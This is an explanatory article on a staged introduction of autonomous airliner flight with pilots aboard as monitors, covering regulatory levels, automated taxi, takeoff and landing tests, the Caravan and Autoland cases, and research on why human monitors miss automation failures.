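# Introducing autonomous flight with pilots on board as monitors before removing them

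## What a staged introduction of autonomous flight means

A staged introduction of autonomous flight is a proposal to replace human pilots with software in steps on large passenger and cargo aircraft, which the law currently requires to have at least two pilots. At first, the software flies the whole trip while pilots stay in the cockpit to monitor it and take control if it fails. Later, the aircraft fly without pilots on board. The proposal differs from plans to cut the crew from two pilots to one, but people often discuss them together, which causes some of the confusion about "pilotless planes".

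### The cockpit today

On an airliner today, one pilot flies while the other monitors, handles the radio and reads the checklists, and they usually swap roles for the next flight. Before departure, they load the route into a flight management computer as a series of points with heights and speeds. The crew normally switches on the autopilot soon after takeoff, and it steers the aircraft along that route. The autopilot can also land the aircraft at airports with suitable radio guidance, and crews use automatic landing mainly in fog and low cloud.

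Pilots do the rest. They taxi to the runway, take off and talk to air traffic controllers. When a controller asks for a new heading or altitude, a pilot dials it in. Pilots also choose a way round a thunderstorm or divert to another airport, and when something breaks, they work out what failed and what still works. *The Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), a paper from Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute, describes this kind of automation as a relay, in which the pilot starts an automated sequence and takes over again when it ends. A crew therefore expects to take back control several times on an ordinary flight, even when nothing has gone wrong.

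About fifty years before ATI published its paper, flight decks still commonly held five people: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. The de Havilland Comet, which entered service in 1952, needed only four because one person handled both navigation and radio. The Boeing 747-300 of 1983 had two pilots and a flight engineer, and the Airbus A350 of 2015 has only two pilots. Better voice radio let pilots speak to controllers themselves. Inertial and later satellite navigation took over the navigator's calculations, and computers that monitor the engines, fuel and hydraulics replaced most of the flight engineer's panel.

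Thomas Edwards of the US space agency NASA, whom ATI quotes, asked whether one pilot is "a logical stepping stone on the way to zero pilots". The earlier crew reductions support that progression less than they seem to. Each one removed a specialist with a fairly well-defined job and left two people who could fly the aircraft and do whatever the new machine could not. Without pilots, the software would have to do that work too, including the parts that nobody has written down.

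Autonomous flight need not mean software that imitates a pilot task by task. ATI warns against building a "mechanical horse", a machine that copies the old animal when a car would serve better. Some cockpit tasks exist only because two humans have to coordinate, and these could disappear.

### The supervised stage and its neighbours

In the supervised stage, flight software flies the aircraft gate to gate, from leaving one parking stand to reaching the next. "Flight software" here means the whole automated system, including its sensors and flight computers. The people in the cockpit are monitoring pilots, who have no routine flying to do. An intervention is any moment when one of them takes control or overrides the software. Test flights have already shown some of this. FLYER, a British aviation magazine, pictured an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed itself while its two pilots'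 hands hovered over the controls.

Four other arrangements look similar from a distance. The table sets them beside the supervised stage.

| Arrangement | Who flies | Who monitors | Pilots aboard | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's autopilot use | Two pilots, with an autopilot for much of the route | Both pilots | Two | The pilots disconnect the autopilot and fly with what still works |
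| Supervised stage | Flight software, gate to gate | Monitoring pilots | Two | A monitoring pilot intervenes |
| Extended minimum crew operations (eMCO) | Pilots with an autopilot, one of them alone for parts of the cruise | The pilot at the controls | Two, one of them resting at times | The pilot at the controls acts alone and calls the other back |
| Single-pilot operations (SiPO) | One pilot with an autopilot | The same pilot, with help from onboard systems or the ground | One | The pilot deals with it; if the pilot collapses, software or someone on the ground must take over |
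| Remote supervision of an empty cockpit | Flight software | A remote supervisor, possibly of several aircraft | None | The software has to cope, with instructions from the ground if the link holds |

Monitored autonomous flight most closely resembles today's use of autopilot, and during cruise the two might look the same to a visitor in the cockpit. They differ in who chooses the next action. A pilot using an autopilot tells it what to do and routinely resumes control. In autonomous flight, the software would decide which runway exit to take, how to detour round weather and whether to abandon a landing, and the pilot would take control only if someone thought the software had gone wrong.

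eMCO and SiPO are plans for fewer pilots. EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, a rulemaking document from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, describes the first as the operation of large passenger aeroplanes by a single pilot during cruise. The second pilot is still aboard, asleep or resting, and returns for the descent. SiPO does away with the second pilot for the entire flight, in aircraft that now need two. Neither plan hands the flying to software. A person flies in both, with more help than today and less company, and according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) the agency could not sufficiently show that one pilot in today's cockpits would be as safe as two.

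Two things can change: who flies the aircraft and how many pilots are aboard. eMCO and SiPO reduce the number of pilots but leave a human flying. The supervised stage has software fly the aircraft and keeps both pilots in the cockpit. Remote supervision of an empty cockpit makes both changes at once.

The two are partly connected, though. If the only pilot aboard falls ill, someone or something else has to land the aircraft, and ATI describes two ways to arrange this. One is onboard software that can ultimately take control from an incapacitated pilot. The other, which ATI calls distributed crewing, puts a second pilot at a station on the ground, so the co-pilot is "displaced" rather than replaced. An airliner with the onboard software would already carry a good part of the flight software that the supervised stage needs. An airliner with a co-pilot on the ground needs much less new technology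 aboard, but it depends on people and a data link outside the aircraft.

Distributed crewing and remote supervision both involve someone on the ground, but in distributed crewing that person helps a pilot in the cockpit who can act if the link fails, while a remote supervisor oversees an aircraft with no pilot aboard. Passengers may not first encounter remote supervision on large airliners. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) suggests that air taxis may be among the first passenger aircraft to fly without a pilot aboard who makes or supervises every decision.

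### Where EASA's levels put it

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts uses of AI in aviation into four broad levels, based on how much the system decides and how much a human can still control. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no direct link to a user or a decision. At Level 1, it helps a person to perceive, analyse or decide. Level 2 systems take decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with limited or no real-time human intervention.

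EASA (2024) draws finer distinctions in its concept paper on machine learning, issued as guidance for developers. It divides the levels by authority, which it defines as the ability to decide without the other party's approval. In Level 1A the system improves the information a person sees, and in Level 1B it suggests options, such as a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or amend. In Level 2A the human keeps full authority. For example, the system might decide to continue an automatic landing, but the pilot can still break it off and go around. In Level 2B the human has partial authority. The system makes some decisions relatively independently, shares an understanding of the situation with the pilot, and can renegotiate the division of tasks during the flight. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew.

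At Level 3A, the human can only override selected decisions, "upon alerting", when safety requires it. For example, an operator might watch a fleet of drones and end one flight when an alarm sounds. At Level 3B, no human takes part.

The supervised stage belongs at Level 2, most naturally 2B, but it is close to the boundary with Level 3, where flight without pilots aboard belongs. EASA makes it a strong condition of Level 2 that the person can intervene in every decision or action of the system. Pilots who follow the flight continuously and can override any of the system's decisions or actions meet this condition. If the airline's procedures instead tell them to sit back until an alarm sounds, the operation is much nearer to 3A, even with two people in the cockpit, and EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. The supervised stage is defined as having pilots who watch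 throughout but intervene only on failure, so its level would depend on the details of the procedures.

An AI level in this scheme reflects the system's highest capability and does not change with the phase of flight, as levels of automation can. Flight software designed from the outset to work with an empty cockpit might therefore count as Level 3 while pilots are still in the cockpit, depending on how the applicant describes its use. The 2024 scheme classifies only systems that contain machine learning, meaning software whose behaviour engineers train from data. Flight software made entirely of conventional code would fall outside it, however much of the flight it handled.

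Level 2 requires that the pilot be able to intervene, but a pilot who has watched an uneventful flight for six hours may not notice an error in time. EASA acknowledges that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones.

The level matters in practice because the rules for Level 2 are further along than those for Level 3. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that EASA's first proposed AI regulations, from November 2025, cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. Level 3 has only exploratory guidance, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June. It covers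 operations where the human is remote or absent.

Certifying flight software is not easy at Level 2 either. In its 2024 guidance, EASA said it would not at first accept machine learning in the two most critical classes of airborne software and hardware, because it lacked agreed ways of showing compliance for them. A component whose failure could by itself crash an airliner belongs in the most critical class, so a developer would have to keep machine learning out of it or wait until EASA accepts it.

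EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) puts eMCO and single-pilot flights at Level 2, around 2035, and advanced automation at Level 3, between 2035 and 2050, with full autonomy probably later still. Airlines would therefore fly with fewer pilots before software took over the flying, whereas the supervised stage reverses that order. EASA calls the 2035 date a prediction drawn from industry, not a target, and it based the later dates on the AI of early 2023, so the dates are weak evidence of what the technology will allow and probably better evidence of caution. For comparison, ATI recorded in 2019 that an executive of the manufacturer Embraer hoped to offer single-pilot capability by 2020–25.

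### Three claims for staging

The case for a supervised stage consists of three arguments, each of which can succeed or fail independently of the others.

One claim is that supervised flights produce evidence about the software's safety at low risk. The software has to handle real weather, traffic and equipment faults, and when it makes a mistake, a pilot corrects it and engineers study the recording. Over many flights, this should show whether the software reaches an equivalent level of safety, meaning that flights without pilots would be at least as safe as the two-pilot flights they replace. The main doubt is that even a very large number of good flights may prove little about flights without pilots, because fatal failures are so rare and pilots are so likely to step in before anyone learns what the software would have done.

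John Hansman, an aeronautics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told an interviewer that automating the aircraft had never been the issue. ATI quotes him as saying the issue is "Could you put paying customers in the back of that airplane?" A staged introduction could help by getting passengers used to the software. They would fly with a crew aboard for years, see that nothing went wrong, and mind less when the crew was removed. But they may come to trust the software only when pilots are watching it.

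The remaining claim is that the supervised stage leads to the removal of the pilots. Much of the economic case depends on this. By ATI's figures, crews account for up to 13% of an airline's operating costs excluding fuel and propulsion, and pilots account for about two thirds of the crew cost on an aircraft with two pilots and three cabin crew. Large American intercontinental airlines employ more than twelve pilots for each aircraft. During the supervised stage, an airline pays for both the new system and the pilots. It saves money on pilots only once they are removed, so it has a strong reason to move beyond this stage. Even so, it may stay in the supervised stage indefinitely, like the many metro lines whose trains run automatically with a driver still in the cab.

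## How software flies an aircraft from gate to gate

Flight software would take over many jobs, some of which today's autopilot and flight management computer already do. ATI's *The Journey Towards Autonomy in Civil Aerospace* (2020) charts a flight without pilots from push-back to engine shutdown. It marks taxiing, avoiding other aircraft, exchanging messages with controllers and choosing an approach as functions that would be new, but not checklists or guidance down to the runway.

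Crews today use a succession of automated sequences that handle much of the work in the air, but much less of it on the ground, on the radio and after a serious failure.

### From the stand to the runway

The software needs a plan before the aircraft moves. At present an airline's dispatchers work out the route and fuel, and the pilots check the figures and load them. ATI expects an autonomous aircraft to gather the weather, runway, takeoff weight and fuel data and show the result to whoever is monitoring. Starting the engines is closer to full automation. On a modern airliner a pilot turns a switch, and a computer spins the engine up, adds fuel, ignites it and monitors the temperature. If the start goes wrong, the computer can usually abandon it. Sensors already report whether the doors are shut and the flaps are set, so software can complete much of a checklist. The missing information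 is mostly about conditions outside the aircraft. Ground staff currently have to tell the pilots, over a headset or with hand signals, that the tug has disconnected and that nobody is standing near an engine.

Taxiing is harder to automate. Pilots steer airliners by hand between the stand and the runway, following a controller's spoken directions. Pierre Bizet, an engineer and pilot at Airbus's research subsidiary, UpNext, told Aerospace America that software would need positions accurate to the centimetre to do this, while accuracy to within metres is enough to avoid a collision in the air. Wings have grown longer to save fuel, and the A350 has a wingspan of 64.7 metres.

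GPS alone does not meet that standard. Jonathan Rigaud, who leads Airbus UpNext's Optimate project on automated taxiing and pilot assistance, told FlightGlobal (2025) that it lacks sufficient "robustness and integrity". Optimate therefore combines several sensors. Cameras can tell a fuel truck from a painted line, but they need light and clear air. Lidar, which times reflected laser pulses, measures shapes and distances precisely, though fog and heavy rain weaken it. Radar works in bad weather but gives a coarser picture. The software combines data from these sensors with GPS and inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's own movement, so an error in one source shows up as a disagreement with the others.

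Once the sensors have detected an object, the software has to predict where each wingtip will sweep in a turn and whether a baggage tractor will give way, and distinguish a plastic bag on the centreline from a wheel chock. The aircraft can lose a wingtip if the software dismisses a solid object as harmless, but an aircraft that brakes for shadows can block a taxiway or stop on a runway that someone else is about to use.

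Airbus UpNext first tested this on an electric truck with an A350 cockpit inside. At Toulouse the truck simulated a departure from a gate and taxied automatically across the airfield in contact with the tower. Its collision-avoidance software treated the truck as though it had an A350's wings. At Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, the team also tested software that proposed taxi routes and left the choice to the controllers. *Airbus at Vivatech* (Min, 2026) reported that the project had passed 400 hours of testing by June 2026, and *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (Comoglio, 2026) put the final total at 500 hours on the tarmac. After the Paris tests, the company declined to share initial results with Aerospace America or to describe how it would measure success, so outsiders know how long the truck was tested but not how often it lost its way or failed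 to detect an obstacle.

Fewer tests have used a real airliner. Airbus UpNext put the system into an A350-1000 test aircraft, ran it on the ground in real traffic in March 2025, and planned a gate-to-gate flight with a simulated weather diversion for early 2026. In June 2026, Airbus (2026) still described that flight as upcoming, and it is unclear whether it has taken place since. It would be the closest a large aircraft has come to the supervised stage.

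Pilots normally take off by hand. In January 2020 Airbus (2020) reported an automatic takeoff that used onboard image recognition and no radio signals from the airport. The software must also decide whether to stop, which is probably harder than keeping straight and lifting the nose. Before each takeoff the crew uses the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather to calculate a decision speed, known as V1, above which they have to continue even if an engine fails, because the aircraft may no longer be able to stop on the remaining runway. Pilots will stop for almost any warning at low speed, but close to V1 they stop only for something that would make the aircraft dangerous in the air.

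Software is well suited to handling a clean engine failure, because if thrust drops while the speed is below V1, it can apply the brakes faster than a person could react. It is poorly suited to handling a loud bang with normal readings, a vehicle creeping towards the far end of the runway, or an iced-up speed sensor that feeds a wrong number into the calculation. Pilots judge such things in a second or two, partly from noise and vibration that sensors may not record. Airbus's published totals count takeoffs and landings, so they do not measure how well the software would judge a takeoff that it ought to abandon.

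### Climb, weather and other traffic

Software needs the fewest new capabilities between takeoff and descent, because the autopilot already follows the planned route. The crew decides when to leave that route. When the weather radar in the nose shows rain ahead, pilots choose how widely to go round it, ask the controller for permission and check that they have enough fuel. Software can do the calculations better. It can check every airport within range against the forecast, runway length and remaining fuel in the time a pilot takes to find one chart.

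Airbus has built part of this. In its DragonFly tests on an A350-1000 (Airbus, 2023), the aircraft responded to the simulated incapacitation of a crew member by generating a new flight path that took account of terrain, weather and flight zones. It also communicated with air traffic control and the airline's operations centre. Optimate extends the idea to ordinary bad weather. If the system detects a problem at the destination, it alerts the crew and the controllers and identifies the best alternative airport, but the crew decides whether to go there. In the supervised stage, the software would make that decision and turn the aircraft, and a monitoring pilot would have to object to stop it.

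Avoiding collisions in the air is easier for an airliner than for most other aircraft. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and directs one crew to climb and the other to descend. On some Airbus types, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre. The system can't detect a glider, balloon or drone that transmits no signal, so pilots are supposed to spot those through the window. The automated replacement for that lookout, which engineers call detect and avoid, has to find the object with radar or cameras, estimate its course and choose a way past it. *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* (Ryan, 2026) notes that Reliable Robotics, an American company that automates small cargo planes, tested such equipment earlier in 2026. Small cargo planes need it more than airliners do because they spend more of their time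 at low altitude and at airports where some aircraft have no transponder.

### Understanding air traffic control

Controllers direct much of an airline flight by voice. One might tell a crew to turn left to heading 240 and descend to ten thousand feet. The crew repeats the instruction, and the controller listens for mistakes. To do the crew's part, software has to recognize its own call sign on a crowded frequency, turn the speech into text, extract the instruction and the number, check that obeying would not send the aircraft toward a mountain or a storm, read the instruction back, and then carry it out.

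Static, accents and fast talking all make transcription hard. A system that gets 99 words in 100 right may still transcribe heading 240 as 340, and the only protection then is the controller noticing the error in the readback. Even a perfect transcript would not be enough. Controllers ask questions and drop the standard phrases when they are busy. They also tell a crew to enter the runway after the landing Airbus has passed, which is useful only to someone who can see the Airbus. Pilots also learn a lot from instructions meant for other people, and an alert crew notices if a controller clears another aircraft onto the runway where they are about to land.

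Text messages avoid some of these problems. Airliners and controllers already exchange some instructions over a data link, and software could read those without speech recognition. Text works well in cruise, where a half-minute delay does no harm, but much less well in the last few miles of an approach. Airbus is also working on speech, and Optimate includes a virtual assistant meant to interpret controllers' clearances. Airbus gives no figure for how often the assistant interprets them correctly. The American demonstrations have mostly relied on people to understand controllers, which matters when judging the results.

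### Approach, landing and parking

In most automatic landings today, the autopilot follows radio beams sent up from the runway by an instrument landing system, levels off just above the surface and keeps the aircraft straight while the brakes slow it. Sébastien Giuliano told Airbus's own magazine that aircraft able to land themselves rely on such beams or on GPS signals. He led an earlier Airbus project, ATTOL (Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing), which aimed to do without either.

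A camera-based landing relies on image-recognition software, trained on video of many approaches, to find the runway in the picture and mark its edges. Using the runway's real length and width, the software calculates from its shape in the image how high the aircraft is, how far away it is and how far it is to one side. If the runway looks lopsided, the aircraft is off the centreline. The autopilot then uses the calculated position much as it would use the radio beam.

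Airbus (2020) reported that the project made more than 500 test flights over two years. About 450 of them gathered video for training and tuning the software. Six tested autonomous flight, each with five takeoffs and landings, so the evidence comes from about thirty of each. The aircraft was an A350-1000, according to AIN's *Airbus Demonstrates Autonomous Flight with ATTOL Project* (2020). Thirty landings are enough to show that the method can work, but they provide little evidence of how it handles low sun, a dirty lens, snow over the markings or a runway the software has never seen. Cameras also work poorly in fog, when crews now use automatic landing most. That may be why Airbus currently presents the camera as an additional, independent source of position. In June 2026 it described its camera-based landing system as still in the research phase and "far from commercial certification".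 One constraint is that onboard computers must process high-resolution video in real time on limited power. Airbus's engineers must also be able to account for every line of code.

In a go-around, the crew breaks off the approach and climbs away, perhaps because the aircraft is too fast, the wind has shifted or another aircraft is still on the runway. Many autopilots can fly the climb once a pilot has pushed the thrust levers forward, but the software would also have to decide when to go around. Speed and height are easy to check, because the aircraft measures them continuously and an airline can write down the limits. Detecting an aircraft on the runway is the same problem as detecting the baggage tractor, except that the software has to spot the obstacle from a kilometre or more away while approaching it at about 250 kilometres an hour.

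After touchdown, automatic brakes slow the aircraft, and on some Airbus types they can adjust the braking for a runway exit the pilot chose in advance. The aircraft then taxis to its stand. At many large airports, a display in front of the stand shows the pilot which way to steer and when to stop, so the last few metres may be among the easier to automate, provided the stand is clear. ATI counts the automatic engine shutdown at the end as new, though the task is short.

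### When no checklist fits

Arne Stoschek, who ran an Airbus automation project in Silicon Valley, told Airbus that the key challenge is how a system "reacts to unforeseen events". Airliners handle foreseen events fairly mechanically. Sensors detect a fault, a screen displays its name, and a checklist appears with the steps in order. But if a burst tyre throws debris into the wing, one hydraulic system might drain, the flaps might stick half out, and a fuel reading might fall, which could mean either a leak or a cut wire. There is a checklist for each fault but none for the combination, and one checklist may require equipment that the crew has switched off while following another.

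To deal with this, software has to work out which readings are reliable, find out what the aircraft can still do, and choose a runway that suits the aircraft's current condition. It has an advantage in the last step because it can quickly recalculate the landing distance at forty airports for stuck flaps and weak brakes. However, it may fail at the earlier steps. A pilot can look out at the wing, try the controls gently at a safe height, or ask the cabin crew what they heard. Engineers can give software some equivalents, but only for kinds of damage that they have anticipated or that appear in its training. Learning during the flight would help in principle, but ATI considers it riskier than learning under controlled conditions and expects early systems to learn offline.

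Emergency Autoland, made by the American cockpit electronics company Garmin, avoids most of the problem by landing the aircraft soon, whatever has happened, without trying to diagnose the cause. The system picks a suitable airport, flies there, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts the engines down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified it in 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. It has since spread to piston aircraft and light jets, according to AIN (2026), and RTTNews put the number of aircraft with the system at about 1,700.

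Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, and AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) is the fullest account. A twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet out of Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency systems engaged automatically, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and flew a wide circle to line up with the runway. The pilots were able to fly, but they were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the pressure had gone. They therefore left the system on and watched it, ready to take over, until it landed the aircraft safely.

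That was a small instance of the supervised stage, with software flying and two monitoring pilots who chose not to intervene. It also showed how little the system communicates. Autoland falsely broadcast "pilot incapacitation". The tower treated the King Air as an aircraft with no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway "if you can hear me", and told another pilot that the airport was closed. Other aircraft kept clear, as they should in an emergency, but an airport could not function if airliners flew like this every day. The method also depends on the aircraft handling normally and a runway being near, and a crew can't count on either after serious damage over an ocean.

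### How control changes hands

On today's airliners, a pilot engages the autopilot with one button and disconnects it with another on the control column or sidestick, or by pushing hard enough on the controls. A warning sounds when it disconnects. The autopilot may also disconnect by itself, typically when sensor readings conflict, leaving the crew to take control, sometimes at a bad moment. Flight software could hand over control this way only while someone in the cockpit is ready to take it. If airlines plan to remove the pilots later, the software has to keep flying with the sensors that still work, and it would make sense to build and test it that way from the start.

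ATI lists an immediate override among the things a monitoring crew needs. A pilot can override a single decision without taking over the whole aircraft, for example by rejecting the airport the software has chosen and letting it fly to a different one, which is how Optimate treats diversions. Garmin's emergency system doesn't allow partial overrides. The King Air's operator described it as "binary (all-or-nothing)" and gave this as one reason the pilots left it engaged. Partial overrides are more useful, but they create a risk that the pilot and the software will each leave control of the speed to the other.

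Software can also take control from the pilot. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, when Garmin's system detects erratic flying, it first steadies the aircraft, then checks whether the pilot responds, and takes over only if nobody does. It makes the same check after an automatic emergency descent, and anyone in distress can also start Autoland by pressing a button. The check protects a pilot who is flying erratically for a good reason, but it does not help if a confused pilot is still conscious and pressing buttons.

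### The Caravan flights

Software has flown furthest from gate to gate in the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop that carries light freight and that one pilot may legally fly. Joby Aviation, a Californian air-taxi company, bought the system from a start-up called Xwing in 2024. In September 2026 Joby's Caravan crossed the United States from Concord, California, to the coast of North Carolina, stopping at Phoenix, Fort Worth and an air force base in South Carolina. *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026) gives the distance as 3,199 miles. The aircraft taxied, took off, navigated and landed with no control inputs from the safety pilot aboard, and it changed its route around thunderstorms. Remote supervisors oversaw it from up to 2,323 miles away. Joby says the system has completed more than 400 flights and 800 automated hours in total.

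The flight with "no control inputs" still involved human work. Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) describes a remote pilot on the ground who is the pilot in command, supervises the flight, updates the flight plan and talks to air traffic control over the aircraft's radios. A person may therefore well have chosen the route around the storms. The crossing is good evidence that software can handle a small aircraft on the ground and in the air, at several airports and over a long distance, but it is hardly any evidence that software can talk to air traffic control or, perhaps, choose a route.

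Joby had flown further a year earlier. During a US Air Force exercise in the Pacific, its Caravan covered 7,342 miles in 43.7 hours, again with a safety pilot and mostly under supervision from Guam, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes Landmark U.S. Defense Exercise with Autonomous Flight Technology* (2025). About two thirds of those miles came from the ferry flight out and back, and a long ocean crossing includes few of the difficult parts of flying. Nearly all these figures are the company's own. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* confirms an autonomous landing in Hawaii on 29 July 2025, although the Air Force had helped pay for the trials.

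Reliable Robotics has flown the whole sequence with nobody aboard. On 21 November 2023 its Caravan taxied, took off, flew a circuit and landed at Hollister, California. Aviation Week reported that the flight lasted about 12 minutes, including the taxi. A remote pilot supervised from 50 miles away, observers on the ground watched the sky, and four FAA inspectors attended. The flight shows that the sequence works without a pilot aboard to catch mistakes, in a setting that the organisers had made as simple as they could. The company is seeking FAA certification for the system. In October 2026 it flew a Caravan at Albuquerque, New Mexico's largest commercial airport, where civil and military aircraft mix. The FAA did not say whether a safety pilot was aboard.

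These flights are still a long way from automated airline service. A Caravan has one engine, fixed landing gear, an unpressurized cabin and wings about a quarter as long as an A350's, so fewer things can go wrong and it has more room on a taxiway. Neither company has published how often a safety pilot or remote supervisor had to step in across all its flights. No airliner has carried paying passengers from gate to gate under software control.

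Some of the missing data may come from the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program (eIPP), a federal trial that includes both the Albuquerque flight and Joby's tour. The US Department of Transportation and the FAA run the program, which is named for electric aircraft that take off vertically but also admits conventional ones such as the Caravan. Daleo (2026), in *DOT’s 26-State Electric and Autonomous Aircraft Trials Officially Begin*, reported in July that it would last at least three years, cover 26 states and let companies operate aircraft that the FAA has not yet certified, so that the agency can use the results to write its rules. The first flights, by the electric-aircraft maker Beta Technologies, delivered manufactured organs in Maryland and Virginia. In the Albuquerque project, one of eight, Reliable's airline plans autonomous cargo flights to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado. Regular cargo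 flights would expose the software to bad weather, delays and impatient controllers, because they would not be limited to days chosen for a demonstration.

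## What the monitoring pilot does and how monitoring fails

The safety pilots on the Caravan flights and the crew of the King Air had the same job of watching software fly and stepping in if it went wrong. Airline pilots already do some of this whenever an autopilot is on. The FAA (2022) expects them to be "aware" when the automation is no longer performing a function safely, and to correct the problem in time. It has accepted training and procedures, or a failure alert, as grounds for assuming they will be aware. In the supervised stage, the pilots would have little to do except monitor for hours at a time.

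### From noticing to recovering

Suppose the flight software misrecognizes a controller's spoken instruction and starts descending to 4,000 feet instead of 14,000. A monitoring pilot first has to notice that the altitude on the display is not the one the controller gave. The pilot then has to work out why, since the software may have misrecognized the instruction, the pilot may have misheard it, or the controller may have changed it. Finally, the pilot decides whether to correct that one altitude or disconnect the software, takes control, and recovers by levelling off and climbing back. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, break human decisions into a similar chain of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They point out that safety analyses have traditionally treated the operator only as a protection against the machine's hazards,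 although operators fail too.

The steps take very different amounts of time. A pilot can notice a loud alarm almost instantly but may never notice a slow drift. Disconnecting an autopilot takes about a second if the pilot's hand is near the button. Diagnosis time varies more. In a moving flight simulator, 24 people took roughly 2.5 to 4.5 times as long to respond to an unforeseen malfunction as to automation that had reached a known limit. Recovery time depends on the aircraft as well as the pilot, since jet engines can take several seconds to go from idle to full thrust.

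In a 1968 circular, since superseded, the FAA assumed that a pilot would respond to an autopilot malfunction within three seconds in climb, cruise and descent, and within one second on a low approach. These times started when the pilot recognized the malfunction, so they excluded recognition itself, the step that long hours of monitoring make hardest. For takeoff, US rules add a margin to the stopping distance equal to two seconds of travel at V1, the decision speed, according to Code7700, a reference site for professional pilots.

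| Phase | Time available | Allowance for the pilot | Hardest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Usually minutes | Three seconds after noticing (1968) | Noticing and diagnosing |
| Approach, from 500 feet | About 40 seconds to the runway on a normal slope, less if the nose drops | One second after noticing (1968) | Noticing early enough to recover |
| Takeoff roll, near V1 | A second or two | Extra runway equal to two seconds at V1 | Deciding whether to stop |

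In cruise, a crew normally has time for all five steps unless one of the pilots is asleep or has just woken. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), a guidance document on autopilots, allows for slower crew responses there than near the ground. Below 500 feet, it calls for evaluating whether pilots can intervene adequately, both in failures that would be hazardous without intervention and in any likely to occur more than once in ten million flight hours. An alert pilot can abandon an approach in the roughly forty seconds between 500 feet and touchdown, but has only about four seconds left if the software misjudges the runway at 50 feet.

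The takeoff roll leaves the least room for a late reaction. The FAA's *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* estimates that crews reject about one takeoff in 3,000, so a long-haul pilot who makes eight takeoffs a month would reject one about every 30 years. In one accident, the crew felt a vibration at 120 knots, but the captain didn't begin to stop until four to eight seconds later, when the aircraft was just above V1. Two tyres had failed, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 35 knots. At 150 knots an airliner covers about 77 metres per second, or about 600 metres in eight seconds.

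Stopping can also be the wrong decision. Of the 97 overruns after rejected takeoffs counted in the guide up to 2003, 55% began above V1, and in about half the aircraft could have continued the takeoff. The decision would be harder for a monitoring pilot, because the software might already have noticed the fault and correctly decided to continue. Above some fairly low speed, it would probably be safer to leave the decision to the software. Pilots could keep a veto below about 80 knots, where more than three quarters of rejected takeoffs begin and almost none end in an accident. The software would then have no effective supervision during the fastest part of the takeoff roll, even with two pilots aboard.

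### When nothing goes wrong for hours

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed targets late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in equal steps, one each second. They had to press a key whenever the pointer made a double step, which happened every few minutes at irregular intervals. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more than a quarter in the last half hour. Most of the decline came early, after about 30 minutes.

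A cockpit makes it easier to stay alert than Mackworth's laboratory did, because pilots have alarms, a colleague to talk to, and good reason to care about the result. But his volunteers had a signal to find every few minutes, while a monitoring pilot might wait months for a serious software error. His percentages don't apply to airliners, though it would be surprising if the decline disappeared.

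*Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014) describes an experiment closer to real flying, in which 18 working Boeing 747-400 pilots flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a NASA simulator. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked each pilot whether their current thought was about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else. Each pilot answered eight times, for a total of 144 answers. Thoughts unrelated to the flight made up 21% of answers when the pilot was on course to meet the assigned altitudes and speeds, and 7% when the pilot was missing them. Their share was highest, at 25%, when nobody was operating the automation.

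More automation did not make pilots' minds wander more. Pilots using the higher of two levels devoted more of their thoughts to planning ahead (56% against 29%) and about the same share to unrelated matters. At both levels, their attention drifted when the flight was going well. That is a problem for the supervised stage, in which good software would make nearly every flight go well and pilots would seldom need to intervene. The experiment probably understates the problem, because an arrival into New York is busy and short, and the pilots knew that someone behind them would soon ask what they were thinking.

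### Trusting the software too much

A pilot can be awake and still fail to check the automation. In a 2010 research review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated overtrust largely as a matter of where people direct their attention. An experiment that Parasuraman ran with two colleagues in 1993 illustrates this. Volunteers steered a cursor onto a target and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for them. Those whose automation was equally reliable throughout caught about a third of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability caught about 80%.

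When watching the gauges was their only job, the volunteers caught nearly all the failures. They could evidently monitor well enough, but when they had other work to do, they stopped looking at a system that seemed to work without their attention. Rarely checking a system that rarely fails is a sensible use of time on most days, but it means missing the failure when it comes. The review found the same tendency in experts, and neither practice nor instructions reliably removed it.

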